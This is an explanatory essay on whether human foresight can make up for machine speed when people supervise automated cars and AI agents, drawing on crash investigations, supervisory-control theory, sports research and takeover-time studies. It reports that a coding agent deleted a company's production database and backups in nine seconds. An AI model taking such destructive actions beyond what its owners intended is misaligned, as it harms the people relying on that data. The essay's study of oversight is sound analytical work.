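# Whether human anticipation can compensate for machine speed in supervising AI

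## What it means to supervise a faster machine

In human supervision of automated systems, a machine does a task while a person watches and can stop, correct or replace what it does. Engineers have relied on this arrangement for decades in aircraft, power stations and factories. Companies now apply it to cars that steer themselves on motorways and to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning and taking actions with software tools. Supervision has long been difficult because the machine often acts faster than the person can follow, or in more places at once, so a supervisor who waits for an alarm or a visible failure may step in too late. A common argument is that people make up for their slowness by seeing trouble early and using information the machine lacks. Two recent accidents illustrate the problems that this foresight and knowledge would have to overcome.

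On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 miles an hour, with its hands-free system controlling the steering and speed. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and avoided the Honda, but the Ford hit it, and the Honda's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported on the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The Ford's data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system before the impact. The driver's attention had been on the infotainment screen.

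In the other accident, on 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company that serves rental businesses. It did so with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists a 30-hour outage. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote that he had alerted the provider's chief executive within ten minutes. Ten minutes is quick for a person, but it is more than sixty times as long as the deletion took. The provider later restored the data, Tom's Hardware reported.

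The two supervisors were late for different reasons. Crane had no realistic chance of interrupting the deletion once it began. In San Antonio, the Ford's driver was late more because of inattention than reaction time. The Chevrolet's driver told the NTSB that the Honda had no tail or hazard lights on, yet she still avoided it. The Chevrolet may have blocked the Ford driver's view, but its swerve out of the lane would have warned a driver who was watching the road.

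### Three kinds of speed

"Faster than a person" can mean how quickly a machine reacts, how many actions it takes per minute, or how many copies of it run at once. Foresight may help a great deal with one of these and hardly at all with another.

The familiar kind of speed is reaction speed. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) reports that even in ideal conditions a person needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control after a signal, and reactions in most real work are slower. It also cites a set of experiments in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving a control. Driving is a different task, but the Ford in San Antonio would have covered about 52 metres in that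 time. A machine's quick reaction helps only when the machine has detected the hazard, and the NTSB concluded that a stationary vehicle, approached at highway speed in the dark, was probably beyond what the Ford's collision-avoidance systems could handle.

Action rate is a separate problem, and even a modest rate can make supervision impractical. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines requests, dozens of items an hour. At forty an hour, she would have ninety seconds to review each item, which is enough to read an email, but she would have no time for anything else and so no reason to use the agent. Reviewing only the overall pattern would save her time, but the individual actions may each be harmless, and the damage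 may show only after many of them have gone out.

If she supervises ten such agents, the ninety seconds become nine. People in control rooms faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes control "fanning out" from one supervisor to many subordinate systems. Fitts and his co-authors thought a person doing demanding mental work was "essentially a one-channel computer", able to attend to one problem at a time, and the only solution they saw was to add more people.

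A supervisor who expects a sudden event can prepare for it, so foresight could offset slow reactions. But when an AI acts at a high rate, she has to guess which action to check, and when many copies are running, she also has to guess which copy to watch. In the PocketOS deletion, one agent took one action, so neither problem arose.

### What the supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the standard account of this kind of work, which he called supervisory control. In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense of the term, a computer runs a process through its own sensors and actuators, while a person sets the starting conditions, receives information and occasionally makes adjustments. They compare it to managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries.

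Sheridan divided the job into five functions. The table gives the 1984 definitions in brief, with examples from a car and a coding agent. (Sheridan and Hennessy write "instruct" where later authors, Baum and colleagues among them, write "teach".)

| Function | What the supervisor does | In a partly automated car | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what to automate and when to shut it down | Chooses the route and where to use hands-free mode | Chooses the task and what is off limits |
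| Teach | Programs the plan into the computer | Sets the speed and following distance | Writes instructions and grants access |
| Monitor | Watches normal operation and makes small adjustments | Watches the road | Reads the agent's actions as they happen |
| Intervene | Breaks into automatic control to stop it or handle an emergency | Brakes or steers | Blocks an action or stops the run |
| Learn | Uses the experience to plan better | Notes where the system copes badly | Reads the logs and changes the instructions |

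These functions repeat at different rates. The supervisor monitors and adjusts in very short cycles, intervenes and re-instructs in longer ones, and applies what they learn to planning only at long intervals. A faster machine therefore makes some parts of the job harder than others. It leaves less time for monitoring and intervening, but a person can spend a week on a plan whether the machine will carry it out in an hour or in nine seconds.

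Baum and colleagues build on this to argue that watching an agent closely enough to catch each mistake defeats the purpose of delegating to it, so most of the useful supervision has to happen before and after the run. They call setting rules and limits in advance "anticipatory oversight". In Sheridan's terms, that is planning and teaching, and it does not require the supervisor to notice anything. From here on, "anticipation" has a narrower meaning, which is acting or preparing on early signs of a problem, before it occurs or an alarm sounds. Its opposite is reactive supervision, where the person steps in only after an alarm, a request or a visible failure.

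How much monitoring a driver must do depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and only Levels 2 and 3 matter much here. At Level 2, which includes the Ford's hands-free mode, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and detect hazards and automation failures. At Level 3, which works only under limited conditions, the car monitors the road and the driver may look away, but must be ready to respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume control. A Level 2 driver therefore needs anticipation all the time, since there may be no warning, while a Level 3 driver's job is designed to be largely reactive.

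### Earlier knowledge and different knowledge

Psychologists call a watchful supervisor's grasp of events "situation awareness." The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A driver behind the Chevrolet in San Antonio could perceive that it had suddenly left the lane, understand that something was probably blocking the road, and project that her own car would reach the same spot within seconds, perhaps without slowing down.

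Projection matters most when the machine is faster than its supervisor. Perception and understanding give her an accurate picture of the present, but if a failure has already begun, she is too slow to stop it. Only projection gives her a head start, and it helps only if it is longer than the time she needs to act. But projection depends on perception and understanding. The Ford's driver was looking elsewhere and so had little to project from. Fitts and his colleagues made much the same point about air traffic control in 1951: nobody can decide well in an emergency without having understood the traffic just before it.

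Contextual judgement differs from anticipation because it uses knowledge of the situation that is not in the machine's inputs or instructions. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control, an elevator operator sees that a passenger is about to step in and presses a button to reverse the closing door. If the door has a sensor that would register the passenger a second later, the operator's advantage is anticipation, because he knows the same thing sooner. If he instead keeps the door open when the corridor is empty because he remembers that a guest in a wheelchair asked him to wait, he is using contextual judgement. No door sensor, however fast, would register that request.

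In practice, anticipation and contextual judgement often occur together, as when a driver who knows that a school is about to let out slows down before any child is in sight. But they can fail separately. Better sensors and prediction in machines reduce the lead that people gain from anticipation, while the advantage of contextual judgement shrinks when somebody gives the machine the missing information or a way to look it up.

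People can lack the context too. The PocketOS agent used an access token that the company had created for routine work on web domains. Crane wrote that they would never have stored it if they had known it could also delete production data. A person reading the agent's plan that morning might well have known that the database was irreplaceable but not that the agent could destroy it.

### The old division of labour

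The belief that people bring judgement and machines bring speed dates back at least to 1951, when Fitts and nine other psychologists, advising on the future of American air traffic control, listed what each does better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the list's eleven statements. Machines were judged better at responding quickly and with force, repetitive work, storing information briefly, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. People were judged better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement.

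Foresight is not on the list, though one could infer it from the items that are. Someone who recognises patterns and remembers similar situations ought to be good at seeing what comes next, and Fitts and his co-authors explained judgement in roughly those terms, as drawing on past cases that resemble the present one without matching it. But the 1951 report contains no measurements showing that people predict better than machines.

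The report also did not recommend having people monitor machines, the arrangement that later became normal. It described people as poor monitors, prone to boredom and inattention in long quiet stretches, and urged "great caution" in assuming that they could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. It also predicted that pilots who relied on automation would lose some of their skill. Its working principle was that machines should monitor people. Anyone who cites the list in favour of human supervision therefore omits Fitts's doubts about people as monitors.

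The list has since drawn many critics, some of whom object that automation changes the work itself, so designers cannot hand over the machine's half and leave the human half as it was. In 1962 Fitts called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou defend it as a rough approximation of how designers divide work, but concede that machines had by then overtaken people at several of the items. Machine learning now does inductive reasoning, at which machines had had no success at all according to the 1951 report. The list's claims about machine speed have only become more true, but its claims about human judgement need testing.

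Sheridan and Hennessy reported a general belief that people were far better than any computer at handling non-routine circumstances in complex industrial processes. They explained this belief partly by the fact that nobody could write down the criteria for good control in those circumstances. Accordingly, in nuclear plants, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards for extreme abnormalities, while operators took the follow-up actions and managed the less threatening failures. This division is sensible, but it depends on what engineers could specify in 1984. An AI system that learns from examples does not need written criteria.

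### What it would take to compensate

Sheridan wrote in *Automation* that some combination of people and machines working together is "better than either by itself". This claim compares the combination with the person alone and with the machine alone. We can use the first comparison to decide whether to automate, and the second to judge whether human foresight compensates for machine speed. For it to compensate, a supervised machine has to do better than the same machine does unsupervised on the same task.

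This is a stricter standard than it may seem, because supervisors have costs as well as benefits. They stop actions that were fine, they sometimes make things worse by taking over, and they slow the work down. A supervisor compensates only if

harm prevented > harm from mistaken interventions + cost of delay.

A supervisor's detection rate is not enough to determine whether she benefits the company, because it leaves out the cost of delays and of blocking good actions. In a hypothetical example, an agent performs 1,000 actions, ten of which are harmful and cost $100 each. The supervisor catches six of the harmful actions, saving $600. She also blocks 50 good actions at a cost of $5 each, or $250, and her reviews cause delays that cost $200. The company is $150 better off with her. If the delays had cost $400, it would have been $50 worse off, even though she would still have caught most of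 the harmful actions.

Research on oversight often uses a different standard. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening with the aim of "sufficiently mitigating risks". In a talk at the seminar, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz proposed that a supervisor is effective only if she has enough control over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions. These conditions help show where supervision broke down. The Ford's driver had control, through the brake pedal, but was not taking in the facts, while Crane had neither control nor the facts for nine seconds. But a supervisor could meet all three conditions and still add nothing if the machine rarely makes a mistake she would notice.

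The comparison with an unsupervised machine is also awkward for Level 2 cars, since nobody would let one drive with an empty driver's seat. Almost any attentive driver would improve on that, so a comparison with ordinary driving is often more informative. The unsupervised comparison is more realistic for AI agents, because companies do run them without supervision.

Supervision did not change what the machine did in either accident. This is little evidence of how often supervision works, because investigators write reports about crashes, and a driver who sees a stopped car in time and steers round it normally leaves no record. The Chevrolet's lane change, for example, is known only because a crash happened behind it.

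## How foresight buys time, and what it cannot buy

A supervisor's intervention works only if she completes it before the harm becomes unavoidable. The time available to her is the lead time. It starts at the first usable cue, meaning an observable sign that makes a later problem more likely, and ends when nobody can prevent the harm any more. In that time she has to notice the cue, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out:

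lead time ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act.

Suppose a driver needs seven seconds to complete all four steps. (Measured takeover times vary widely, so seven is only an illustration.) At 100 km/h, her car travels about 194 metres in that time. If an alert sounds five seconds before the last moment when braking would help, she is ready two seconds too late. If she instead sees brake lights coming on far ahead, twelve seconds before that moment, she still needs seven seconds but is ready with five to spare because she started earlier.

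Foresight can also shorten the steps. Suppose the seven seconds consist of two to notice, two to understand, one to decide and two to act. A driver who already suspects that the lane ahead is blocked has completed the first two steps before the alert sounds. She needs only three more seconds, so the five-second alert is now enough. Even a cue too weak to justify braking can therefore be useful.

How much a faster machine hurts the supervisor depends on where the cues come from. On a road, the lead time depends mostly on traffic, and a faster computer in the car does not shorten it. With a software agent, many of the cues are the agent's own earlier actions, so the lead time depends on the agent's speed. If it acts every four seconds and the first sign of trouble comes three actions before the damaging one, the lead time is twelve seconds. If the agent doubles its speed, the lead time falls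 to six seconds, and a supervisor who needs seven is too late. A faster agent does not reduce the lead time in this way when the cues exist before the run starts. The access token in the PocketOS deletion would have been such a cue if anyone at the company had known what it permitted.

### Beating a fast ball

Ball sports offer some of the clearest evidence that people can keep up with events that outpace their reactions. A cricket ball bowled at 140 km/h reaches the batter in about half a second. *Accelerating Visual Anticipation in Sport Through Temporal Occlusion Training* (Müller, Morris-Binelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that in cricket, baseball and the return of a tennis serve, choosing a response and making the movement takes longer than the ball's flight. A player who waited to see where the ball was going would therefore miss it.

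Batters manage partly by looking ahead of the ball. They watch it leave the bowler's hand, then move their eyes to where they expect it to bounce and wait for it there. After the bounce they follow it for another 100 to 200 milliseconds. Good batters make the eye movement to the expected bounce point sooner than poor ones.

They also start predicting before the ball is in the air. To test this, researchers film an opponent from the player's viewpoint, cut the video at a chosen moment and ask the viewer where the ball will go. *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition* describes one of the first such studies, in which viewers watched tennis serves that stopped at various moments around the racket's contact with the ball. Experienced players predicted the direction much more accurately than less experienced ones. Researchers can also mask part of the picture,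 such as the racket, to find out which cues a player is using.

Experts also use information that is not in the opponent's movements. *The modulation of event-related alpha rhythm during the time course of anticipation* used clips of 60 deliveries by ten county-level cricket bowlers. Each clip lasted 800 milliseconds, of which only the last 200 came after the ball's release. Viewers were also given the score and the fielders' positions, which hint at what the bowler is planning. Earlier work with the same footage had shown that experts and novices use this context differently. Experts are better at picking out the informative cues and combining them with what usually happens, so their advantage is not simply a matter of "seeing faster", as *Badminton expertise shapes cue extraction and evidence accumulation during perceptual prediction* puts it.

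People can learn to anticipate. In training, the player watches a cut-off clip, makes a prediction and then sees the whole clip. Müller and colleagues pooled 12 studies of this training, with 248 participants in sports from badminton to rugby league. On a mix of accuracy and speed measures, trained players improved more than control groups by 1.21 standard deviations, a large effect. In field tests, where players had to respond physically, the gain was 0.85. Highly skilled players improved too. The studies were small, though, with 5 to 15 people in each group, and checks for publication bias were inconclusive, so the true effect may be smaller.

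Müller and colleagues describe two stages of anticipation. The player uses early cues to position her body, then uses the ball's flight to guide the bat or racket. The first move commits her to little, so she can act on a rough prediction and correct it later. A supervisor can likewise slow a machine slightly before deciding whether to stop it.

But a batter has an easier job than a supervisor in some ways. She knows a ball is coming, roughly when, and from whom, and she has nothing else to watch. A person supervising a car or an agent may wait hours for a problem she has never seen.

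### What kinds of foresight people can learn

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is often wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition is often right. In their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed on when intuition can be trusted. The environment must offer identifiable cues that have a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have had prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

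Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular cases, then used them to train new nurses. Some of the cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A supervisor of a fast machine similarly needs to recognize a problem before the alarm goes off.

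Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. The experts whose forecasts Philip Tetlock studied did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the events being too complex for anyone to forecast. They also describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true.

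A related problem is that a supervisor who stops an agent because its next step looks dangerous usually doesn't learn whether that step would have done any damage. Every needless intervention can therefore look to her like a disaster averted. The athletes in the video studies always saw how the clip ended. A supervisor could practise in a similar way on recordings of runs that nobody stopped, or in a test environment where she can make her prediction and then let the agent carry on.

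She cannot tell from her confidence whether she has the skill. Kahneman and Klein found that people cannot reliably distinguish their sound intuitions from their faulty ones. They also argue that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors, for example, may be good at assessing accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. By the same reasoning, a programmer who can tell early that an agent's code will not work may not be able to sense when the agent is about to misuse its access. And if the company replaces the underlying model, some of the regularities she has learned may no longer hold.

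### Acting on a cue that may be wrong

Even a skilled supervisor is often unsure whether a cue means trouble. Whether she should act depends on what a mistake would cost in each direction. Let p be the probability that harm is coming, L the loss that intervening would prevent, and C the cost of intervening needlessly. Waiting costs her pL on average, and intervening costs (1 − p)C. She should intervene when the first is larger, which works out as:

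p > C / (C + L).

If L is 50 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. She should step in even if she expects to be wrong 49 times out of 50. The best argument for early action is that a weak suspicion is enough to justify interrupting when the possible harm is much worse than the interruption.

But when harm is rare, the probability that it follows a cue is often below even 2%. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a cue appears before nine of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. That makes about 500 false cues, so only nine of the 509 cues, or 1.8%, are followed by harm. If the supervisor acts on every cue, she prevents losses of 450 but loses 500 through needless interventions, so she would do better to ignore the cue. If she learns to tell the cases apart well enough to halve the false cues, the probability rises to 3.5% and acting on them becomes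 worthwhile.

False cues may also raise the threshold. A needless stop may waste only a minute at first, but by the fiftieth, she may miss a deadline or her employer may stop listening to her. If C increases from 1 to 5, the threshold rises from 2% to 9%, and even the improved cue is no longer worth acting on.

This conflicts with the time condition, because the earliest cues give the most lead time but are usually the least certain. Waiting for better evidence raises p but uses up the time in which an intervention would work. A late intervention may also prevent only part of the harm. If it prevents half, L falls to 25 and the threshold rises to nearly 4%.

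Having a less disruptive response available can avoid the conflict. A driver who moves her foot over the brake loses almost nothing if she is wrong. If the loss from a false alarm is 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 0.2%, so she can prepare on a faint suspicion and brake only if a stronger cue follows. For an agent, the equivalent might be to make a backup or hold back one irreversible action while the rest of the work continues.

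### More systems than one person can watch

So far the supervisor has had one machine to worry about. With several, she can foresee every problem in time and still fail, because she cannot get to them all. Her workload is sustainable only if

number of systems × checks per hour × hours per check < 1.

Ten agents that each need six four-minute checks an hour create 10 × 6 × 4/60 = 4 hours of work every hour, enough to occupy four people without breaks. One person taking the checks in order receives 40 minutes of work in the first ten minutes and completes only ten minutes' worth, so the next check has to wait half an hour. That wait uses up all the lead time of even a cue that comes thirty minutes ahead, and the delay keeps growing.

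Keeping the load just below 1 is not enough either, because checks bunch together. With two of these agents, the load is 0.8. In the simplest queueing model, where checks arrive at random and vary in length around a four-minute average, each check would wait an average of 16 minutes before she started it. At a load of 0.5, the average wait would be four minutes. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes a similar point about robots that occasionally need a person's help. From timings of one robot on each of four tasks, it calculates that ten such robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of an operator's time, but it adds that these averages set no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

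Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can run effectively at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), calculate it as:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort.

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction effort is roughly how long a person must then spend on it. In the agent example, each agent runs for six minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, so the fan-out is 10/4, or 2.5. *FleetScape* (2026) applies a version of the formula to drones that needed a pilot's attention about every 263 seconds. Half the time, this was for a take-off that took about five seconds of attention, and the other occasions took roughly 38 to 51 seconds each. Those figures imply a fan-out of about nine to twelve drones.

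Olsen and Goodrich doubt that better robots could raise fan-out indefinitely, though the formula seems to allow it, because interaction effort grows with the number of robots. The person has to choose which robot to help, work out what has been happening to it, plan a solution and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich think the second step probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. If a robot runs for nine minutes and needs one minute of help, the formula gives a fan-out of ten. If switching among ten robots doubles the help each one needs to two minutes, fan-out falls to 5.5. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in experiments by Olsen and a colleague with simulated search robots, the gains tailed off at about eight robots, though the limit depends heavily on the task.

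Foresight can also lower fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that users often stepped in before a robot detected any problem, for instance when they saw it heading into a dead end. This is good anticipation, but each robot then gets attention sooner and more often, so one person can run fewer of them. People who did not trust a robot also stepped in earlier, whether or not it needed help.

The supervisor could use foresight to decide which checks to skip. If she could tell at a glance that five of every six were unnecessary, the load from the ten agents would fall from 4 to about 0.67, plus the time spent glancing. Software could choose the checks for her, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that a poor measure of need can be worse than taking the robots in turn. Their example is a security system that shows the guard whichever camera has detected the most movement, which in a windstorm would be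 a camera facing trees.

### Running short of time

Overload delays the supervisor's decisions. According to the contextual control model of Erik Hollnagel, a researcher in human reliability, having less time also changes how people choose their actions. The table follows Hollnagel and David Woods's version of the model, as reproduced in *How to assess team performance in terms of control* (Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson, 2012).

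| Control mode | Time the person feels she has | Goals | Basis for choosing an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Abundant | Several | Models and predictions |
| Tactical | Adequate | Several, but limited | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | Just adequate | One or two that compete | Habit and association |
| Scrambled | Inadequate | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Random |

Prediction is the basis for action only in the top row. Lindbom and colleagues explain that as time runs short, people seek less information, compare fewer options and find it harder to predict what will happen. An alarm or another prominent signal can then take over their attention. A supervisor who falls behind therefore loses some of the foresight she needs to catch up. A wrong action makes this worse because it uses up time and leaves the goal further away, but a right one can restore some control.

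In *Testing Hollnagel’s Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues ran what they describe as the first independent test of the model. They asked 24 teams of four, mostly students, to balance supply and demand in a simulated gas network for about an hour. Demand could change at any time, and the teams learned of each change only after it had happened. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the four modes. Of the 280 changes of mode, 275 were between neighbouring rows of the table, as the model predicts.

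The experiment is weaker evidence that lack of time causes the decline, because Stanton and colleagues varied the display and whether team members sat together, but not how much time the teams had. Teams that sat together spent more time in tactical control, so communication matters too. Teams also regained control during the hour, moving up from scrambled to opportunistic control 45 times and from opportunistic to tactical 77 times. Strategic control, which involves long-range planning, was harder to recover. Teams left it 19 times and returned to it only five times.

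## Taking over when the car asks

The driver of a Level 3 car can read until the car issues a takeover request. She then has a time budget instead of a lead time. The time budget is the time between the request and the point by which she must act. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how quickly drivers respond, usually measuring takeover time, which runs from the request (or from the critical event, if there is no request) to the driver's first control action.

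### From the alert to stable control

The driver has to notice the take-over request, look at the road, take hold of the wheel, work out what is happening, begin a manoeuvre and bring the car back under stable control. These steps overlap and do not always happen in that order. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, timed several of them on a Swedish test track. Their 33 drivers could read or use a phone or tablet while the car drove itself. On average, the drivers looked at the instrument display 0.8 seconds after the request and had a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds, but first looked at the road after about three seconds. They switched the automation off after 4.4 to 5 seconds by holding down two buttons.

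By then they had control of the car but had not necessarily taken in the scene. Drivers who got the request well ahead of the hazard kept glancing away, and did not keep their eyes on the road until 9.3 seconds had passed, more than four seconds after they switched the automation off. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, report that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes across situations, perhaps because these movements are largely reflexive. They therefore treat a takeover as starting at the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Even then, a driver may be braking because an alarm went off rather than because she has seen what is ahead. In a 2013 experiment by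 Gold and colleagues, drivers with a seven-second budget acted after 2.89 seconds on average but still had low situation awareness.

The danger often grows after the first action, too. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) analysed 6,206 takeovers from driver-assistance systems on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision (the gap between the vehicles divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

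The drivers may still have braked hard enough, because time to collision can fall after a driver takes over even when her braking will prevent a crash. If c is the closing speed and s is the gap, time to collision starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than c²/s. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, steady relative braking above 1.25 m/s² will avoid a collision, but below 2.5 m/s² the time to collision keeps falling at first.

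### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures how much the averages varied across conditions, so it excludes differences between drivers in the same condition.

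Zhang and colleagues analysed these times in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment that differed in only one way, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect. They also correlated 18 features of the experiments with takeover time across all the conditions. This uses much more data but can confuse one influence with another. Finally, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates each influence while holding the others fixed and allows for some experiments producing slower times overall. The table shows the results of the paired comparisons and the model. The correlations support the effects of urgency and handheld devices but are weak for the rest.

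| Change | Difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available (in the model, low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Audible alert instead of a visual one (in the model, instead of a visual one or none) | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
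| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |

Drivers took over after 2.25 seconds on average in the most urgent conditions, where they typically had eight seconds or less before a collision, and after 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may check her mirrors and adjust her seat first. A quick takeover is therefore not always a good sign, since it often means the driver had to brake or swerve suddenly.

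In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of them had practised. Because drivers do better on a second takeover, the pooled average is probably too optimistic for a driver facing her first request after months of uneventful motorway driving.

In a few experiments, drivers responded 0.54 seconds faster when they could anticipate the request to take over, either because it came on a schedule or because they could guess from the traffic or weather that it was coming. The gain is modest, but it includes only the time saved after the request, and a driver who anticipated very well might not need the request at all.

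In conditions where drivers took longer on average to take over, their times also varied more from driver to driver (the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82). This affects safety because the slowest drivers run out of time. Suppose drivers have six seconds and take 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail of slow responses typical of reaction times, about 0.7% of them will be too late. If holding a phone raises the mean to 3.5 seconds and the standard deviation stays the same, about 2% will be too late. If the standard deviation also rises to 1.5 seconds, more than 6% will be.

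The real tail of takeover times may be longer. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported averages exclude drivers who never responded, and that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep.

### How much time the car should give

Liang and colleagues compiled experiments on different time budgets. The table shows six of them, identified by the car's speed.

| Speed (km/h) | Budgets tested (s) | Mean takeover times (s) | Recommended budget (s) |
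|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | at least 7 |
| 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 8 |
| 97 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 7 |
| 72 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | at least 8 |
| 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |

Drivers usually use only part of the extra time before acting. At 120 km/h, adding two seconds to the time budget lengthened the average takeover time by 0.79 seconds, which left 1.21 seconds more for the manoeuvre. A 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues put the average increase at 0.27 seconds for each second added, which leaves drivers nearly three-quarters of the added time. They can use it to look around, choose between braking and changing lanes, and steer less sharply. Liang and colleagues report that longer budgets generally lead to steadier driving and fewer accidents.

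They also expect the benefit of a longer budget to run out, because a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time and then slowly decline. They have not yet fitted this hypothesis to data, and most of the experiments could not have located the peak. In eight of the eleven they list, the researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest one tested. One team that tried budgets of up to 60 seconds settled on 10 as both safe and efficient, while in another experiment older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

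Liang and colleagues want the car to predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. In the experiments they used for this calculation, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget was six seconds longer, or 8.65 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 290 metres in that time, so it would have to detect the problem from at least that far away. The driver's time budget therefore depends on how early the car detects the problem, and if the car misses it, she may get no request at all.

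### An early request on a test track

In most simulator experiments, the request to take over comes at the moment the hazard appears. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza studied what happens when it comes sooner. Their 48 participants, all Volvo employees, followed another car for 30 minutes. For 33 of them, their own car seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was controlling it with a hidden steering wheel and pedals. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary balloon car three seconds ahead.

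Of these 33 drivers, 17 got the request nine seconds before they would reach the balloon car and 16 got it 18 seconds before. The other 15 participants drove with adaptive cruise control, which managed their speed and distance while they steered, and got no request. Nobody crashed. Drivers with 18 seconds' notice began to steer 3.2 seconds before reaching the balloon car, compared with 2.8 seconds for those using cruise control and 2.5 seconds for those with nine seconds' notice.

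The early request probably helped by giving drivers a chance to see the hazard themselves. The balloon car came into view as they crossed a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it, and the car in front hid it again about three seconds later. Most drivers with the early request had already taken control by then, and 12 of the 16 noticed it. The late request came near the end of that interval. Drivers who got it needed about three seconds to look up, and only six of the 17 noticed the balloon car before the swerve. The paper's counts of who braked when are inconsistent, but its speed records show that the early group slowed slightly.

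Pipkorn and colleagues also dispute the general rule that drivers take over more slowly when they are given more time. By McDonald's estimate, the extra nine seconds they gave drivers should have added 2.43 seconds to the takeover time. It added only 0.58, and the data are compatible with no increase. In the earlier experiments, the hazard was usually already in view and drivers could take over by braking or steering, so they may have waited until it was close enough to need a response. Drivers on the track had to press buttons first and had no visible hazard to time their actions by.

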